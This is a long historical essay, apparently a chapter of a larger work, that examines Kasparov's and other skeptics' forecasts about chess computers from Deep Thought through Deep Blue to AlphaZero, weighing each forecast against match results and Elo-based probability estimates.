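Most of those forecasts concerned Garry Kasparov, the world champion since 1985, who also made forecasts himself. In eight years he went from denying that a computer would beat any grandmaster before 2000 to writing that he had "a few years left."

### "No way"

At a press conference in Paris in January 1988, someone asked Kasparov whether a computer could defeat a grandmaster before 2000. According to Hsu and colleagues, he replied "No way" and offered to advise any grandmaster who had difficulty playing computers.

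His own results probably encouraged him. In 1985 he had beaten 32 chess computers at the same time, according to The Forward's *20 Years Ago, Deep Blue Beat Garry Kasparov* (2017). Deep Thought did not exist when he spoke. Sports Illustrated's *It's Mind Over Matter, 2-0* (1989) gave its age as 18 months in October 1989. But the question required a computer to win only one game against one grandmaster. Even a program of Belle's strength could expect about one point in eleven games against a grandmaster rated 2600, so it would eventually have won a game. Levy, who had little respect for the way programs played, had given them until 1994.

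Ten months after Kasparov's forecast, in November 1988, Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title, at a tournament in Long Beach, California. The machine won five other games, drew one and lost one, and tied for first place with the English grandmaster Tony Miles. Machines were not eligible for prize money, so Miles kept the whole first prize of $10,000.

In *'Deep Thought' in chess*, a New Zealand newspaper column of February 1989, Rocks blamed Larsen's loss on impatience. Larsen had tried to outplay the machine tactically, and Rocks thought he could have saved his reputation by following Levy's advice to do nothing and do it well. The explanation is plausible, but it implies that a grandmaster could no longer play his normal game against a computer and expect to win.

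Rocks also reported Hans Berliner's forecast that a successor to Deep Thought would be stronger than Kasparov within three years. Berliner had been too doubtful in his 1973 paper and was now too confident. Rocks described him as in charge of Deep Thought, but Hsu and colleagues say that the faculty members who worked on chess had no connection with it. Rocks called the programmers' forecasts wildly optimistic. He added that every chess writer who had said "never" had eventually been proved wrong.

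### "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!"

In 1989 Thierry Paunin interviewed Kasparov for the French magazine *Jeux & Stratégie*. Paunin reminded him that Lajos Portisch had lost to a computer called Leonardo and Larsen to Deep Thought, and asked whether a computer would be world champion one day. "Ridiculous!" Kasparov said, in Winter's translation. He said a machine would always be a tool that helped players to work and prepare. "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" he added. He also said nobody would invent a program that surpassed human intelligence, in which he included intuition and imagination. He asked whether Paunin could imagine a machine writing a novel or poetry, or conducting the interview.

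Kasparov's forecast assumes that top-level chess requires the same abilities as writing a novel. Hofstadter had made a similar assumption ten years earlier. Kasparov gave no argument for it, and the games Paunin had just mentioned were evidence against it, since Deep Thought couldn't write novels either. Kasparov also didn't say whether he meant a single game or a match, or what the time limits would be.

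Two readers replied in Winter's column, *Chess Notes*. Bob Meadley of Australia hoped that Kasparov was right but doubted it. He wrote that people had often called Capablanca's play machine-like and Petrosian's cautious, yet both had been world champion. He asked why a program could not have sound technique and strategy without originality. He thought people would be in trouble once programmers could make a computer look at 700,000 positions a second, discard most of them just as quickly and concentrate on the rest. This is a good objection to the argument from imagination, because Meadley accepts that machines have none but denies that a champion always needs it.

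Ludwig Steinkohl of West Germany noted that some players in German, Austrian and Swiss tournaments refused to play computers because such games did nothing for their ratings. He asked whether computers should have Elo ratings too, or play only in special events. While Kasparov was calling computers tools, tournament organizers already had to decide how to treat them as opponents.

Winter suggested two developments that might determine "in due course whether Kasparov was right." Programmers might manage to make computers judge long-term plans, or computers might become so strong at analyzing variations that their inability to plan would matter little by comparison. Kasparov's "never" would be right only if neither happened, and he had argued only about the first.

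Winter illustrated the difficulty with a position from Nottingham in 1936, in which Alekhine resigned to Capablanca. Capablanca later explained that he would have won by putting a bishop on c3, advancing a pawn to h5, putting his other bishop on h3 and his king on f3, and bringing a knight around to d5. A knight check would then have forced Black to give up a rook for a lesser piece. The plan takes at least eight White moves, or about sixteen plies, before Black loses anything, and Deep Thought's ordinary search covered only ten or eleven plies. A program might still have played the plan if its evaluation function happened to reward each step, but it could not have calculated the gain at the end.

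### Calculation and intuition

In the November 1989 issue of *Playboy*, Kasparov explained how he saw the difference between himself and a machine. Winter reprints the exchange in *Garry Kasparov*. Kasparov said he could calculate ten to fifteen moves ahead when each move had only one answer, but such positions were very rare. Usually a move has about five answers, each with five more, so a player has to use intuition and "positional understanding." In those positions, he said, calculating five, six or perhaps seven moves ahead was very good.

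These figures are close to Deep Thought's search depth. In ordinary positions, Kasparov's five to seven moves are 10 to 14 plies, against the machine's 10 or 11. In forced lines, his ten to fifteen moves are 20 to 30 plies, and the machine also looked much deeper there. Kasparov's advantage therefore lay mostly in knowing which lines to follow. With five possible moves at every ply, ten plies make about 9.8 million lines and fourteen make 6.1 billion, so he could examine only a tiny part of them. Edmar Mednis, an American grandmaster, told Sports Illustrated that Kasparov looked at only two or three moves and was much more efficient than the machine.

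Yet pruning had slowed the growth of Deep Thought's search tree to almost the same rate as Kasparov's five answers per ply, without any judgment of which moves were sensible. Intuition still gave Kasparov a far smaller tree, and it also let him judge a position when he stopped calculating. Deep Thought had only its evaluation function for that judgment.

### New York, October 1989

Kasparov played two games against Deep Thought on 22 October 1989 at the New York Academy of Art and received $10,000. The computer was in Pittsburgh and sent its moves by telephone. Kasparov had prepared by studying 50 of its games. Keene wrote in *Deep end*, a chess column, that Kasparov had learned from them that the machine was vulnerable to slow strategic pressure and to openings outside its usual repertoire.

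In the first game, Kasparov played quietly with Black and took control of the light squares. The machine rated its position as favorable after 18 moves and as equal after 27, when Keene considered it strategically lost. Its king moved into the corner and back while Kasparov rearranged his pieces. In the moves Keene printed, the machine was a pawn ahead until move 48, when Kasparov won a bishop. That was 21 moves, or about 42 plies, after Keene judged the game lost, too far ahead for a search of ten or eleven plies to find. The machine resigned after move 52.

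Deep Thought lost the second game because it won a pawn early and neglected its development. On move 16 Kasparov gave up a knight with check, and by move 18 he had won the queen for that knight and a bishop. The machine's operators played on until move 37. Kasparov said afterward that the computer needed to learn how to resign.

Kasparov told reporters that Deep Thought's mind was "too straight and too primitive," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chess King Kasparov Beats Computer*. He said chess was wider than calculation and even logic, and that a player needed fantasy, intuition and some kind of prediction. The first game is good evidence that Deep Thought had this weakness, though Winter thought the weakness might stop mattering.

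Kasparov's two wins over Deep Thought were much weaker evidence that computers would never beat the best players. Sports Illustrated gave his rating as 2,795 and Deep Thought's as 2,551, from which the Elo formula predicts that he would score 1.6 points out of two. If Deep Thought's American rating was about 100 points too high for the international list, the prediction rises to nearly 1.8. So 2–0 was about the expected result for a champion playing an ordinary grandmaster. Murray Campbell also thought that the program had a bug and wasn't looking at the right moves.

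Accounts of what Kasparov forecast after the games differ. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Chess Champ `Mates Computer* (1989), he expected machines to be able to beat strong grandmasters in two or three years. Keene reported that Kasparov thought Deep Thought would approach grandmaster level in that time, a forecast Keene called charitable and optimistic. Keene's version is odd, because Deep Thought already had a grandmaster's rating. By the summer of 1990 it had scored 50 percent in ten tournament-style games against grandmasters. The Crimson's version makes more sense and was about right, although Deep Thought had already beaten Larsen, who was arguably a strong grandmaster. Rocks placed him in the world's top 50, and the Crimson ranked him 96th.

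Less expensive programs also improved quickly. In the Harvard Cup, where grandmasters played computers, the machines scored 9 percent of the points in 1989 and 28 percent in 1992, according to The Computer Museum. If the human teams were equally strong in both years, the computers' deficit under the Elo formula shrank from about 400 rating points to about 165.

Whichever version is correct, Kasparov had given up his Paris forecast. In January 1988 he said that no grandmaster would lose to a computer before 2000, but 21 months later he expected strong grandmasters to be losing by about 1992.

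### "But not Karpov and me!"

When Kasparov visited Harvard in November 1989, an IBM representative announced that part of the Deep Thought team would build a machine to examine a billion positions a second. According to a newsgroup report reprinted in Chess for All Ages' *Deep Thought/Blue in the Early 1990s* (2015), Kasparov answered that computers were not yet a threat to the world champion, and that when they became one he would take the time to find a way to deal with them.

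Kasparov gave the builders a fuller version of his forecast in a private communication, which Hsu and colleagues described in 1990. He accepted that a machine searching a billion positions a second might defeat most grandmasters, but "not Karpov and me!" He argued that the very best players could prepare to exploit machines' special weaknesses, and that human creativity, especially his own, must triumph.

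This forecast is much more precise than "never" because it specifies the speed, the players and the reason. Kasparov drew the reason from experience, since studying Deep Thought's games had just worked for him. But the forecast holds only if a machine's weaknesses last long enough for someone to study them and remain serious enough to decide a match. In 1997 Deep Blue beat him at about a fifth of the speed in his forecast.

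Nobody tested Anatoly Karpov's half of the exception in a match. The closest test was a single game at Harvard in February 1990, when Karpov beat Deep Thought with one hour a side. According to Hsu and colleagues, the machine played one of its best games for 50 moves and then blundered in a clearly drawn position. They had reverted to a slower, two-processor version because of software defects, and they thought a stable six-processor version would have avoided the mistake. Levy's 1997 ranking put Karpov and Deep Blue together in the top four, which does not settle the question.

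### Losses at fast chess, 1994 and 1995

Machines beat Kasparov at fast chess before they beat him at tournament speed. In 1994 a version of the German program Fritz beat him in a five-minute game in Munich. It also beat Viswanathan Anand, Nigel Short and Vladimir Kramnik, according to The Independent's *Kasparov is the only man able to beat Fritz*. The article argued that a strong player learns to judge whether a hole in the pawn structure is a serious weakness, and so doesn't need to calculate the ten or twenty moves before an enemy piece lands there.

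That August, Kasparov lost to Pentium Genius 2 in London, in the first round of the Intel Grand Prix, where each player had 25 minutes a game. The program won the first game with eight minutes to spare and drew the second, which eliminated him. The Independent's *Champion checked by silicon genius* took the result as a sign that human domination was ending. The result settled less than the headline suggests, since Kasparov was visibly nervous, according to The Spectator, and the program had flaws that a strong player could exploit. It went on to eliminate the grandmaster Predrag Nikolic, but Anand used those flaws to beat it easily in the semi-final.

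Read literally, Kasparov's 1989 forecast was already wrong after he lost to the program Genius, because it had not excluded fast games. He responded in The Independent's *How Kasparov beat a Genius* that he was playing "a machine prepared by other human beings." That was true, but it was equally true of the machines he had said would never beat him. He trained against Genius for about 36 hours before a return match in Cologne in 1995, which he won by 1½ to ½. The Independent called the result a close shave.

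### Philadelphia, February 1996

The first match with Deep Blue took place in Philadelphia over six games at tournament speed. According to The Forward, Kasparov wrote in his 2017 book *Deep Thinking* that he had predicted a 4–2 win. He did win 4–2, but an account he gave two decades later is weak evidence of what he expected. Campbell told Horgan (1996), in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, that some people had expected Kasparov to win 6–0 and others had expected the machine to win by a large margin. Campbell had thought the two about equal.

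Kasparov lost the first game on 10 February, the first time a reigning champion had lost to a computer under tournament conditions. He described his reaction that March in a Time essay, *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*. Deep Blue had advanced a pawn to a square where he could easily take it. Taking it would damage his pawn structure and open the board, and he sensed that Deep Blue could probably win the pawn back with a better position. He might have played the move himself, but he believed that a computer could not understand such long-term consequences and would not give up material for them. He wrote that he could smell "a new kind of intelligence" across the table.

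Kasparov later learned that Deep Blue had calculated every line as far as the recovery of the pawn six moves later, so for the machine the move was no sacrifice. Six moves are 12 plies, and the project's manager, Chung-Jen Tan, told Horgan that Deep Blue examined all possible moves to 12 plies and some lines further. Kasparov asked whether a move is intelligent if a computer plays it for completely different reasons from his own. He left the question open and said the explanation had reassured him.

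Kasparov had found a case in which Deep Blue's search arrived at a move he would have chosen by intuition, and a deeper search would probably arrive at more of them. For forecasting, the reason behind the move mattered less than the fact that Deep Blue had found it and won.

The rest of the match gave him better grounds for confidence. He avoided giving the machine anything concrete to calculate toward. He wrote that it drifted without a plan when it could not win material, attack the king or pursue another programmed priority. In one game he slightly changed the order of moves in a familiar opening. A human player would have ignored the change, but the position was no longer in the machine's database, and the machine failed to find a good plan. Kasparov thought his biggest advantage was that he could work out the machine's priorities and adjust, while it could not do the same to him. Within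 a week, both possibilities in Winter's question had received some support, because search had made up for planning in the first game but not in several later ones.

Kasparov won the second game, drew the next two and won the last two. He offered a draw at move 23 of the fifth game, and the IBM team declined. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Chess master wins, saves human race* (1996) reported that the computer had accepted the draw but its operators had overruled it. Campbell, however, told Horgan that Deep Blue never accepts draws and that the decision belongs to the team. Tan recalled Kasparov saying that his early loss was the best thing that could have happened to him, because his original approach would otherwise have failed later in the match, when he had less time to recover.

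Kasparov ended his essay by calling the machine's intelligence weird, inefficient and inflexible, "a kind that makes me think I have a few years left." He no longer predicted that a computer would never beat him. Deep Blue beat him less than fourteen months after the essay appeared. In Talks at Google (2019), he called the first game in Philadelphia the watershed and said the rest was a matter of time after that.

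### Expectations for the 1997 rematch

Most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four of the six points in the 1997 rematch, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997). He had dominated the end of the 1996 match, had just scored 8½ out of 11 at Linares, an elite tournament, and had reached a record rating of 2820. Yasser Seirawan, the American grandmaster who commented on the games for the audience, wrote in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) that he had expected Kasparov to win "quite easily." After the match, he said that a human defeat had been inevitable, whether in 1997 or 2007.

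Computer scientists were not much more confident in the machines. Levinson, a Santa Cruz researcher, felt that Kasparov would do what it took to win, and told UC Santa Cruz that a Deep Blue victory would be "mind-blowing." Tony Marsland had become more confident in computers. In 1991 he gave them 25 years to win a match against the champion, but in February 1996 he told Maclean's (1996) that they would be able to beat any human in another five or ten years. Campbell considered a draw the most likely result, according to Ammon News' *Scientist's warning before robot beat human at chess*, though he seems to have said so only long after the match.

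A rough calculation shows how much the experts' forecast depended on Kasparov's recovery in Philadelphia. His 4–2 win there corresponds to a lead of about 120 rating points. IBM said that the new machine was twice as fast, which is worth about 77 points by the generous rule of 200 points a ply. That reduces Kasparov's lead to 43 points and his expected score to about 3.4 out of six. But he had scored four points from the last five games, which corresponds to a lead of 241 points. Subtracting the same 77 leaves a lead of 164 points and an expected score of about 4.3.

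The experts' figure makes sense if the last five games showed Kasparov's true advantage and the machine gained only speed. But five games are too few to measure his advantage, and the experts were guessing that the machine had gained only speed. Outsiders knew that IBM had remade the chess chip and that the grandmaster Joel Benjamin had worked with the team since August 1996, but they had not seen the result. They allowed for what Kasparov had learned about Deep Blue but not for most of what its builders had learned from him.

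Deep Blue's builders had been more hopeful about its chances. Three weeks after losing in 1996, everyone on the team nodded when Horgan asked whether it was just a matter of time before Deep Blue beat Kasparov easily. Hsu thought even the same machine might win the next match. Tan said they had used a 32-node computer while a 128-node one was in the same building. Outsiders had some reason to discount the team's views, because its members had an interest in another match and had missed their own date of 1992.

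Kasparov's expectations are clearest in a message he wrote to Club Kasparov members after the rematch, which the blog post *Deep Blue* (2005) reprints. He admitted he had "probably" been "too optimistic at the start of the match."

### Which statements were forecasts

Kasparov earned fees and prizes from playing computers, and some of what he said was publicity. In 1989 he told Sports Illustrated that he had to challenge Deep Thought "to protect the human race." The Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times has a milder version, in which he would have to challenge a computer for that reason if one should win. Neither statement is a forecast. He also told Sports Illustrated that no one would care about chess anymore if he lost, which is a forecast about the public rather than about playing strength. Botvinnik had forecast the opposite in 1968.

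| When | What Kasparov said | Kind of statement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1988 | No computer will beat a grandmaster before 2000 | Forecast with a date | Wrong within ten months |
| 1989 | No machine will ever beat him | Forecast without a date | Wrong at fast chess in 1994, in a tournament-speed game in 1996 and in a match in 1997 |
| October 1989 | He must protect the human race | Match talk | None to check |
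| October 1989 | Machines will beat strong grandmasters in two or three years | Forecast with a date | About right |
| November 1989 | When computers threaten him, he will find a way to deal with them | Conditional forecast | Right in 1996, wrong in 1997 |
| 1990 | A billion positions a second will not be enough against Karpov or him | Conditional forecast | Wrong about himself, untested for Karpov |
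| 1996, by his later account | He will win 4–2 | Score forecast | Right |
| March 1996 | He has a few years left | Rough estimate | Wrong after less than 14 months |

Kasparov's "never" is the hardest forecast to classify, because champions often exaggerate to magazines. But he later repeated much the same claim in private to the people building the next machine. By then he had limited it to machines of a certain speed and given a reason for it, which suggests he believed it. His preparation fits the same reading, since he studied Deep Thought's games in 1989 and trained against Genius in 1995. He took the machines seriously as opponents and expected his own work to keep him ahead of them.

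Kasparov's wins were stronger evidence for his expectation that he would keep beating computers than for his reasons for expecting it. They showed that he could find and exploit a particular machine's weaknesses, as he did in New York, Cologne and Philadelphia, but they gave him no information about the next machine, which was considerably stronger each time. His forecasts about other grandmasters improved after he played Deep Thought, and by October 1989 they were more accurate than Keene's. He continued to exempt himself from those forecasts for as long as he kept winning.

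## The 1997 defeat and how the skeptics explained it

Kasparov won the first game of the New York rematch on 3 May 1997 and said that Deep Blue had played just as he expected, according to *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007), a history of the match based partly on interviews. He planned to keep the positions closed and the play slow, so that the machine would have little to calculate toward. The American grandmaster Michael Rohde had described the weakness behind this plan in 1996, when he said that Deep Blue could see all the possibilities but had great difficulty judging whether one position was slightly better than another (quoted in NPR's *A supercomputer beat a human chess champ 30 years ago*, 2026).

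### The games that mattered

The second game went against this theory. By move 16 pawns blocked most of the board, which usually favors a human player, but Deep Blue gradually gained a slight advantage. Kasparov then offered a pawn. Programs tend to take unprotected material, and he expected Deep Blue to do so, giving him time to recover. It left the pawn alone and continued its attack. Kasparov resigned, believing he could not save the game. The next day people who had followed the game on the Internet showed how he could have drawn.

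A machine can decline a pawn without having a plan, because an evaluation function that gives enough weight to other features will sometimes score them above a pawn. The team had spent a year improving Deep Blue's evaluation function. But the skeptics had made forecasts about results, and the machine had won a game in the kind of position where Rohde and Kasparov thought people had the edge.

Kasparov suspected that a person had helped Deep Blue. He demanded printouts of its analysis, but the IBM team refused to provide them during the match. Joel Benjamin, the grandmaster on the team, later explained that nobody would expect a human player to reveal his variations during a match. IBM handed over the printouts the day after the match, but Kasparov complained that they listed the lines the machine had considered but not why it chose its moves. Hoekenga found no real evidence of human help,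 and IBM denied it, according to CBS News' *Almanac*.

The suspicion followed from Kasparov's theory that no machine could judge a quiet position, which meant that a good quiet move had to come from a person. The columnist Charles Krauthammer suggested that Deep Blue had therefore passed a version of the Turing test, in which a machine succeeds if a questioner can't tell it from a human being. This version was very narrow, since Kasparov could question the machine only by playing chess.

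The next three games were draws. Kasparov said of the second game, "It was the loss of the match," and added that he could not recover. In the sixth game he chose an opening he had not used since 1982, played a move out of order on move seven, and resigned after 19 moves, in just under an hour. That game decided the match but provides little evidence about the machine's strategic judgment, because Kasparov's mistake came so early.

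### What six games can establish

Deep Blue won 3½ to 2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. The result refuted any forecast that a machine would never beat the champion in a match, but it was much weaker evidence that Deep Blue was the better player.

A simple model shows how weak the six-game match was as evidence that Deep Blue was the stronger player. The model treats each game as two half points, each of which goes to Deep Blue with the same probability, independently of the others. Equal players then draw half their games on average, and Kasparov and Deep Blue drew three of six. Deep Blue wins the match if it gets at least seven of the twelve half points. For equal players, 924 of the 4,096 equally likely ways to distribute the half points produce a tie, so each player wins the match with a probability of (1 − 924/4,096)/2, or about 39 percent.

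| Kasparov's true strength against Deep Blue | His expected score | Deep Blue wins the match | Tie | Kasparov wins the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 rating points stronger | 4 out of 6 | 7% | 11% | 82% |
| Equal | 3 out of 6 | 39% | 23% | 39% |
| 70 rating points weaker | 2.4 out of 6 | 67% | 18% | 16% |

The result is quite likely if the two were equal or the machine was somewhat stronger. It fits poorly with most experts' prediction that Kasparov would score at least four points, which would have given Deep Blue no more than about one chance in fifteen. The model assumes that Kasparov's chances were the same in every game, though by his own account they fell after the second. But the forecasters had said that computers would never beat the best players, with no exception for matches in which nerves affected the champion's play.

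Karpov, who Kasparov had predicted in 1990 would also not lose to a computer, asked for a match to "uphold the honor of mankind's chess players" but did not get one. IBM soon closed the project. Kasparov (2010) wrote in the *New York Review of Books* that he would have liked his chances in a 1998 rematch if he had prepared better. The table gives some support to this view.

Matches with other programs settled the question of strength about eight years later. In 2003 Kasparov drew matches with two commercial programs, winning one game and losing one in each. In June 2005 the machine Hydra beat Michael Adams of England, one of the world's ten highest-rated players, by 5½ to ½. Under the same model, an equal opponent would do that well against Adams only about three times in a thousand (13/4,096). Deep Fritz then beat Kramnik, the reigning champion, by 4 to 2 in late 2006. An equal opponent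 would do at least that well 19 percent of the time, so this match alone is weaker evidence than the one against Adams, but the two together made it hard to doubt that the best programs were stronger. By 2010, Kasparov wrote, a $50 program would crush most grandmasters.

### Hofstadter, Smyslov and Kasparov

Hofstadter changed his mind fifteen months before Deep Blue, a program that only played chess, won its 1997 match against Kasparov. In February 1996, after Deep Blue won the first game of an earlier match in Philadelphia, he told a reporter, "My God, I used to think chess required thought," and said he now realized that it did not. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but said that a program could bypass deep thinking in chess, just as it is possible to fly without flapping wings. He had abandoned the assumption on which his 1979 forecast depended.

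He also ranked chess lower among human activities than he once had. In 1979 he had treated it as a creative pursuit with no upper limit to excellence, like composing music or writing literature. In 1996 he called it cerebral but said it lacked the emotional depth of music. He added that he would find it "a terrible thing" if a computer created music or literature at an artistic level.

In a 2007 interview Hofstadter said he would not have predicted that "a rather boring kind of chess program architecture" would defeat the champion, "but it doesn't matter, it still did it." He clearly admitted his error and did not reinterpret his forecast to make it seem correct, but he continued to deny that such a program had any intelligence.

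Smyslov conceded for a different kind of reason. On 30 April 2004 he was working on a book of his sixty best games, and the computer had found "one mistake after another" in a win he had considered among his finest. He said the computer could now outdo anyone. In 1963 he had argued that machines lacked fantasy. In 2004 he said only that they had exposed how many errors a former champion made at his best, not that they had acquired fantasy. López-Ortiz had reached the same conclusion about grandmaster games after 1997.

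After beating Deep Thought in 1989, Kasparov said that a computer able to beat the world champion could also read the best books, write the best plays, and know everything about history, literature and people. "That's impossible," he concluded, in a passage Hoekenga quotes. His "never" assumed that any machine able to win would have these other abilities too. Deep Blue refuted that assumption by winning without them, though the match didn't settle whether a machine would ever write a good play.

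In his 2010 essay Kasparov wrote that Deep Blue was "only intelligent the way your programmable alarm clock is intelligent." He added that losing to a $10 million alarm clock had not made him feel any better. By then he thought the superiority of computers "had always been just a matter of time," though in 1989 he had called the idea of a computer champion ridiculous.

Kasparov's 2017 book *Deep Thinking* shifted the argument from chess to intelligence in general. In a conversation published in Greek by Skai as *Ο Γκάρι Κασπάροφ για όσα δεν καταλαβαίνουν οι οραματιστές της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, the journalist Damir Marusic said Kasparov had argued in the book that human and machine intelligence differ in kind as well as in degree. Kasparov replied that the previous six months had increasingly confirmed this.

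*Kasparov on machine intelligence* (Friedel, 2026) contains English excerpts from a *Washington Post* interview. Kasparov said that things people find hard, such as computation and chess, had turned out relatively easy for machines, while walking, recognizing a face and picking up an object had turned out extremely hard. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. In the Greek version, Kasparov adds that the pioneers of artificial intelligence wrongly expected machines to reproduce human thinking. Kasparov himself had assumed much the same about any machine that could beat him.

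Kasparov now accepts the defeat and jokes about it. In *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I'm Still Rooting for AI*, a post of 17 September 2026 supporting the development of artificial intelligence, Kasparov (2026) called himself the first knowledge worker to lose his job to a machine in the AI era. In fact, he remained world champion until 2000 and retired in 2005.

### Dreyfus's defense

Hubert Dreyfus conceded much less. On 12 May 1997, the day after the match, he appeared on The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer and dismissed talk of the brain's last stand as "hype." According to Hoekenga, he said the match had "no significance at all" for the question of whether computers would become intelligent like people. He told her in January 2007 that this was still true.

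Dreyfus also defended his 1965 sentence about amateur chess. "That wasn't a philosophical claim. That was a fact," he told Hoekenga, explaining that he had been listing what computers could not do then. The text supports him on that sentence, but his defense does not apply to his forecasts of 1965 and 1972, in which he blamed slow progress in chess on the digital computer itself.

He also argued that because chess has formal rules, winning at it by brute force shows nothing interesting about intelligence. Both of his early works had already distinguished formal from nonformal activities, but they also distinguished chess from the simple games that a program could win by counting out the possibilities. In 2007 he described chess as a domain where brute force works, without mentioning that he had once classified it as one where brute force would fail.

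Dreyfus compared Deep Blue to an ape that climbs a tree and thinks it is making progress toward the moon. He had used nearly the same image in 1965, when strong chess was among the things he thought programmers could not achieve this way. By 2007 programs played strong chess, and only human intelligence was still out of reach. The comparison may be right about human intelligence, but it had already proved wrong about chess.

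The Dreyfus brothers apparently wrote *From Socrates to Expert Systems* in about 1997, since they described the millennium as "only three years away." They said that master-level performance had "remained out of reach" for programs that follow the rules of masters, and that such systems were "at best competent." Their scheme places a competent chess player in class A, one class below expert on the American scale, and a master one stage higher. Belle and Deep Thought had both reached that higher stage by 1988.

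They could reply that Belle and Deep Thought won by searching and were not expert systems. But their main example of a failed expert system was Samuel's checkers program, which also searched and which they called one of the best expert systems ever built. By that standard, Belle and Deep Thought should count as successful expert systems.

Others continued to attribute stronger forecasts to Dreyfus. The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* reports that his 1992 book said formidable chess computers would forever remain science fiction. The item quotes no sentence from the book, and by 1992 Deep Thought had been beating grandmasters for four years. The phrase is much closer to Levy's 1973 remark that an electronic world champion belonged in a science fiction book.

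### Did chess turn out not to need intelligence?

Many commentators responded to the 1997 defeat by narrowing their idea of thinking. Shannon had foreseen the dispute in his 1950 paper. He wrote that people generally believed skillful chess required thinking, so a successful chess machine would force them either to accept that machines could think or to narrow their idea of thinking.

The skeptics had a reasonable case. Until strong programs existed, every strong player was a person, so nobody could tell whether chess skill was possible without the other abilities people have. Deep Blue showed that it was possible. Skeptics who changed their minds about what chess requires were learning from the evidence, as people did when the first airplanes showed that flight did not require flapping wings.

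Some critics had taken this position before the defeat. The philosopher John Searle called chess a trivial game in The New York Times' *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, published in February 1996, just after Kasparov had won. He told Hoekenga that both players can see everything relevant, unlike in poker or everyday life, so the difficulty comes only from the number of possible moves. He therefore did not change his standard in response to the 1997 result.

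IBM encouraged the modest interpretation. The company said publicly that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence, because it did not imitate human thought when choosing a move. Richard Korf, a computer scientist at UCLA, objected in a paper just before the match that the technology was classic artificial intelligence, and that the field would be left with only its failures if it stopped counting each success as AI. Harris and Amsler (1997) debated the same complaint on the Humanist discussion list in *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI*. *Deep Blue and human intelligence*, also circulated there, called the machine less "intelligent" than the stupidest person.

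There is also good evidence for the suspicion that people changed the standard. On the day the match began, The Economist's *Fool's mate* (1997) observed that people were already changing it as computers came close to meeting it. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, had told his students in 1996 that computers would need many years to challenge the best players. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), he admitted that he had been wrong and noted how many people were rushing to say that the machine was not really intelligent. He agreed that it was far from having general intelligence, but he was willing to call it "a little bit intelligent."

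In MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games* (2007), the philosopher Daniel Dennett attacked the excuses that machines don't play chess the way human beings do and that what they do isn't really playing chess. In a passage reprinted in Bioethics Today's *Gary Kasparov and other protein machines*, he asked, "Well, then, what would be really playing chess?"

Searle told Hoekenga that Deep Blue never literally played chess, because it did not know that one piece was a knight and another a rook. On his view, people use the machine to play chess, as they use an abacus to add. That may be a sound point about understanding, but it does not work as a defense of the forecasts, because it would make them true by definition. If no computer can play chess, no computer can beat the champion, and Euwe and Smyslov would not have needed their arguments about creativity.

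Dennett went further, describing Kasparov's brain as itself "a massively parallel search engine" with excellent rules of thumb for ignoring unpromising lines (quoted in Boing Boing, 2007). The evidence for this is thin. Neil Charness, a psychologist at Florida State University, followed one player for nine years as he rose from weak amateur to one of Canada's leading masters. According to Hoekenga, the player did not analyze positions any more extensively at the end than at the beginning, though he had learned more about chess. Dennett could say that the extra search was unconscious, but Charness's result is not evidence of it.

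A skeptic's statements before the 1997 defeat usually show whether he changed his standard afterward. Searle's reply was consistent with his earlier position. Hofstadter changed his view of chess, but he said so openly and accepted that his forecast had been wrong. Kasparov had treated chess as a test of general ability in 1989, when he expected machines to fail it, so his alarm clock remark changed the standard. The Dreyfus brothers were also inconsistent, since they had counted Cray Blitz's loss to Levy as evidence for their view.

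Even where the correction is fair, the forecast it explains was still wrong. A skeptic who said that chess required intelligence and that computers would therefore never win was wrong about at least one of those claims, however he defines intelligence.

### What happened to the claim about intuition

De Groot argued more narrowly that nobody can make a master's intuition explicit, so nobody can program it. Deep Blue did not test this claim, because it won without anything like a master's intuition, and its programmers wrote most of its patterns by hand. AlphaZero, which the Google laboratory DeepMind announced in December 2017, was a better test.

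AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and no human games. For each position, its neural network, a large formula with millions of adjustable numbers, gave a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The program played 44 million games against itself. Before each move, it searched about 800 positions, favoring moves that had a high probability or a good result so far. The share of the search that went to each move was usually a better guide to good moves than the network's initial probabilities.

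After the games, the training process adjusted the network to reduce this quantity:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the result of the game, and the sum runs over the legal moves. The formula also has a small penalty for very large weights. If the network estimated +0.2 and the player lost, the first term is (−1.2)², or 1.44. An estimate of −0.6 would have made it only 0.16, so training lowers the estimate for similar positions. The second term moves the network's first guess toward the moves that the search ranked highest. A better first guess improves the next search, and the process repeats.

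In 2018 DeepMind reported that its program AlphaZero had played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the strongest conventional program. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, a score of about 57 percent, which corresponds to a lead of roughly 50 rating points. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish and about 1/3,300 as many as Deep Blue. In three minutes it still examined some 11 million positions, compared with the hundred or so that a master considers.

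The chess engine Stockfish kept its alpha-beta search and in 2020 added a small neural network to evaluate positions, using a design from programs for shogi (Japanese chess). The strongest programs since then have combined learned evaluation with deep search. ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026) therefore oversimplifies when it describes AlphaZero as the program on which all modern chess engines are based.

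In 2024 researchers at DeepMind tried to remove the search. They trained a network with 270 million parameters on positions from 10 million games, using about 15 billion scores that Stockfish had assigned to possible moves. The network scored each legal move and played the one with the highest score, without examining any replies. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 on Lichess. Online blitz ratings use a different scale from international ones, so this does not show that it was stronger than Kasparov, but it was well beyond an ordinary club player.

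That is close to the ability de Groot thought would be hardest to program, seeing what a master sees in five seconds. The programmers did not have to make it explicit, and nobody can read a list of chess rules from the network's numbers. So it was wrong to conclude that nobody can program an ability that nobody can state. It is less clear from the experiment whether strong judgment can develop without search, because the network learned from a program that searches. AlphaZero also learned from the results of its own searches.

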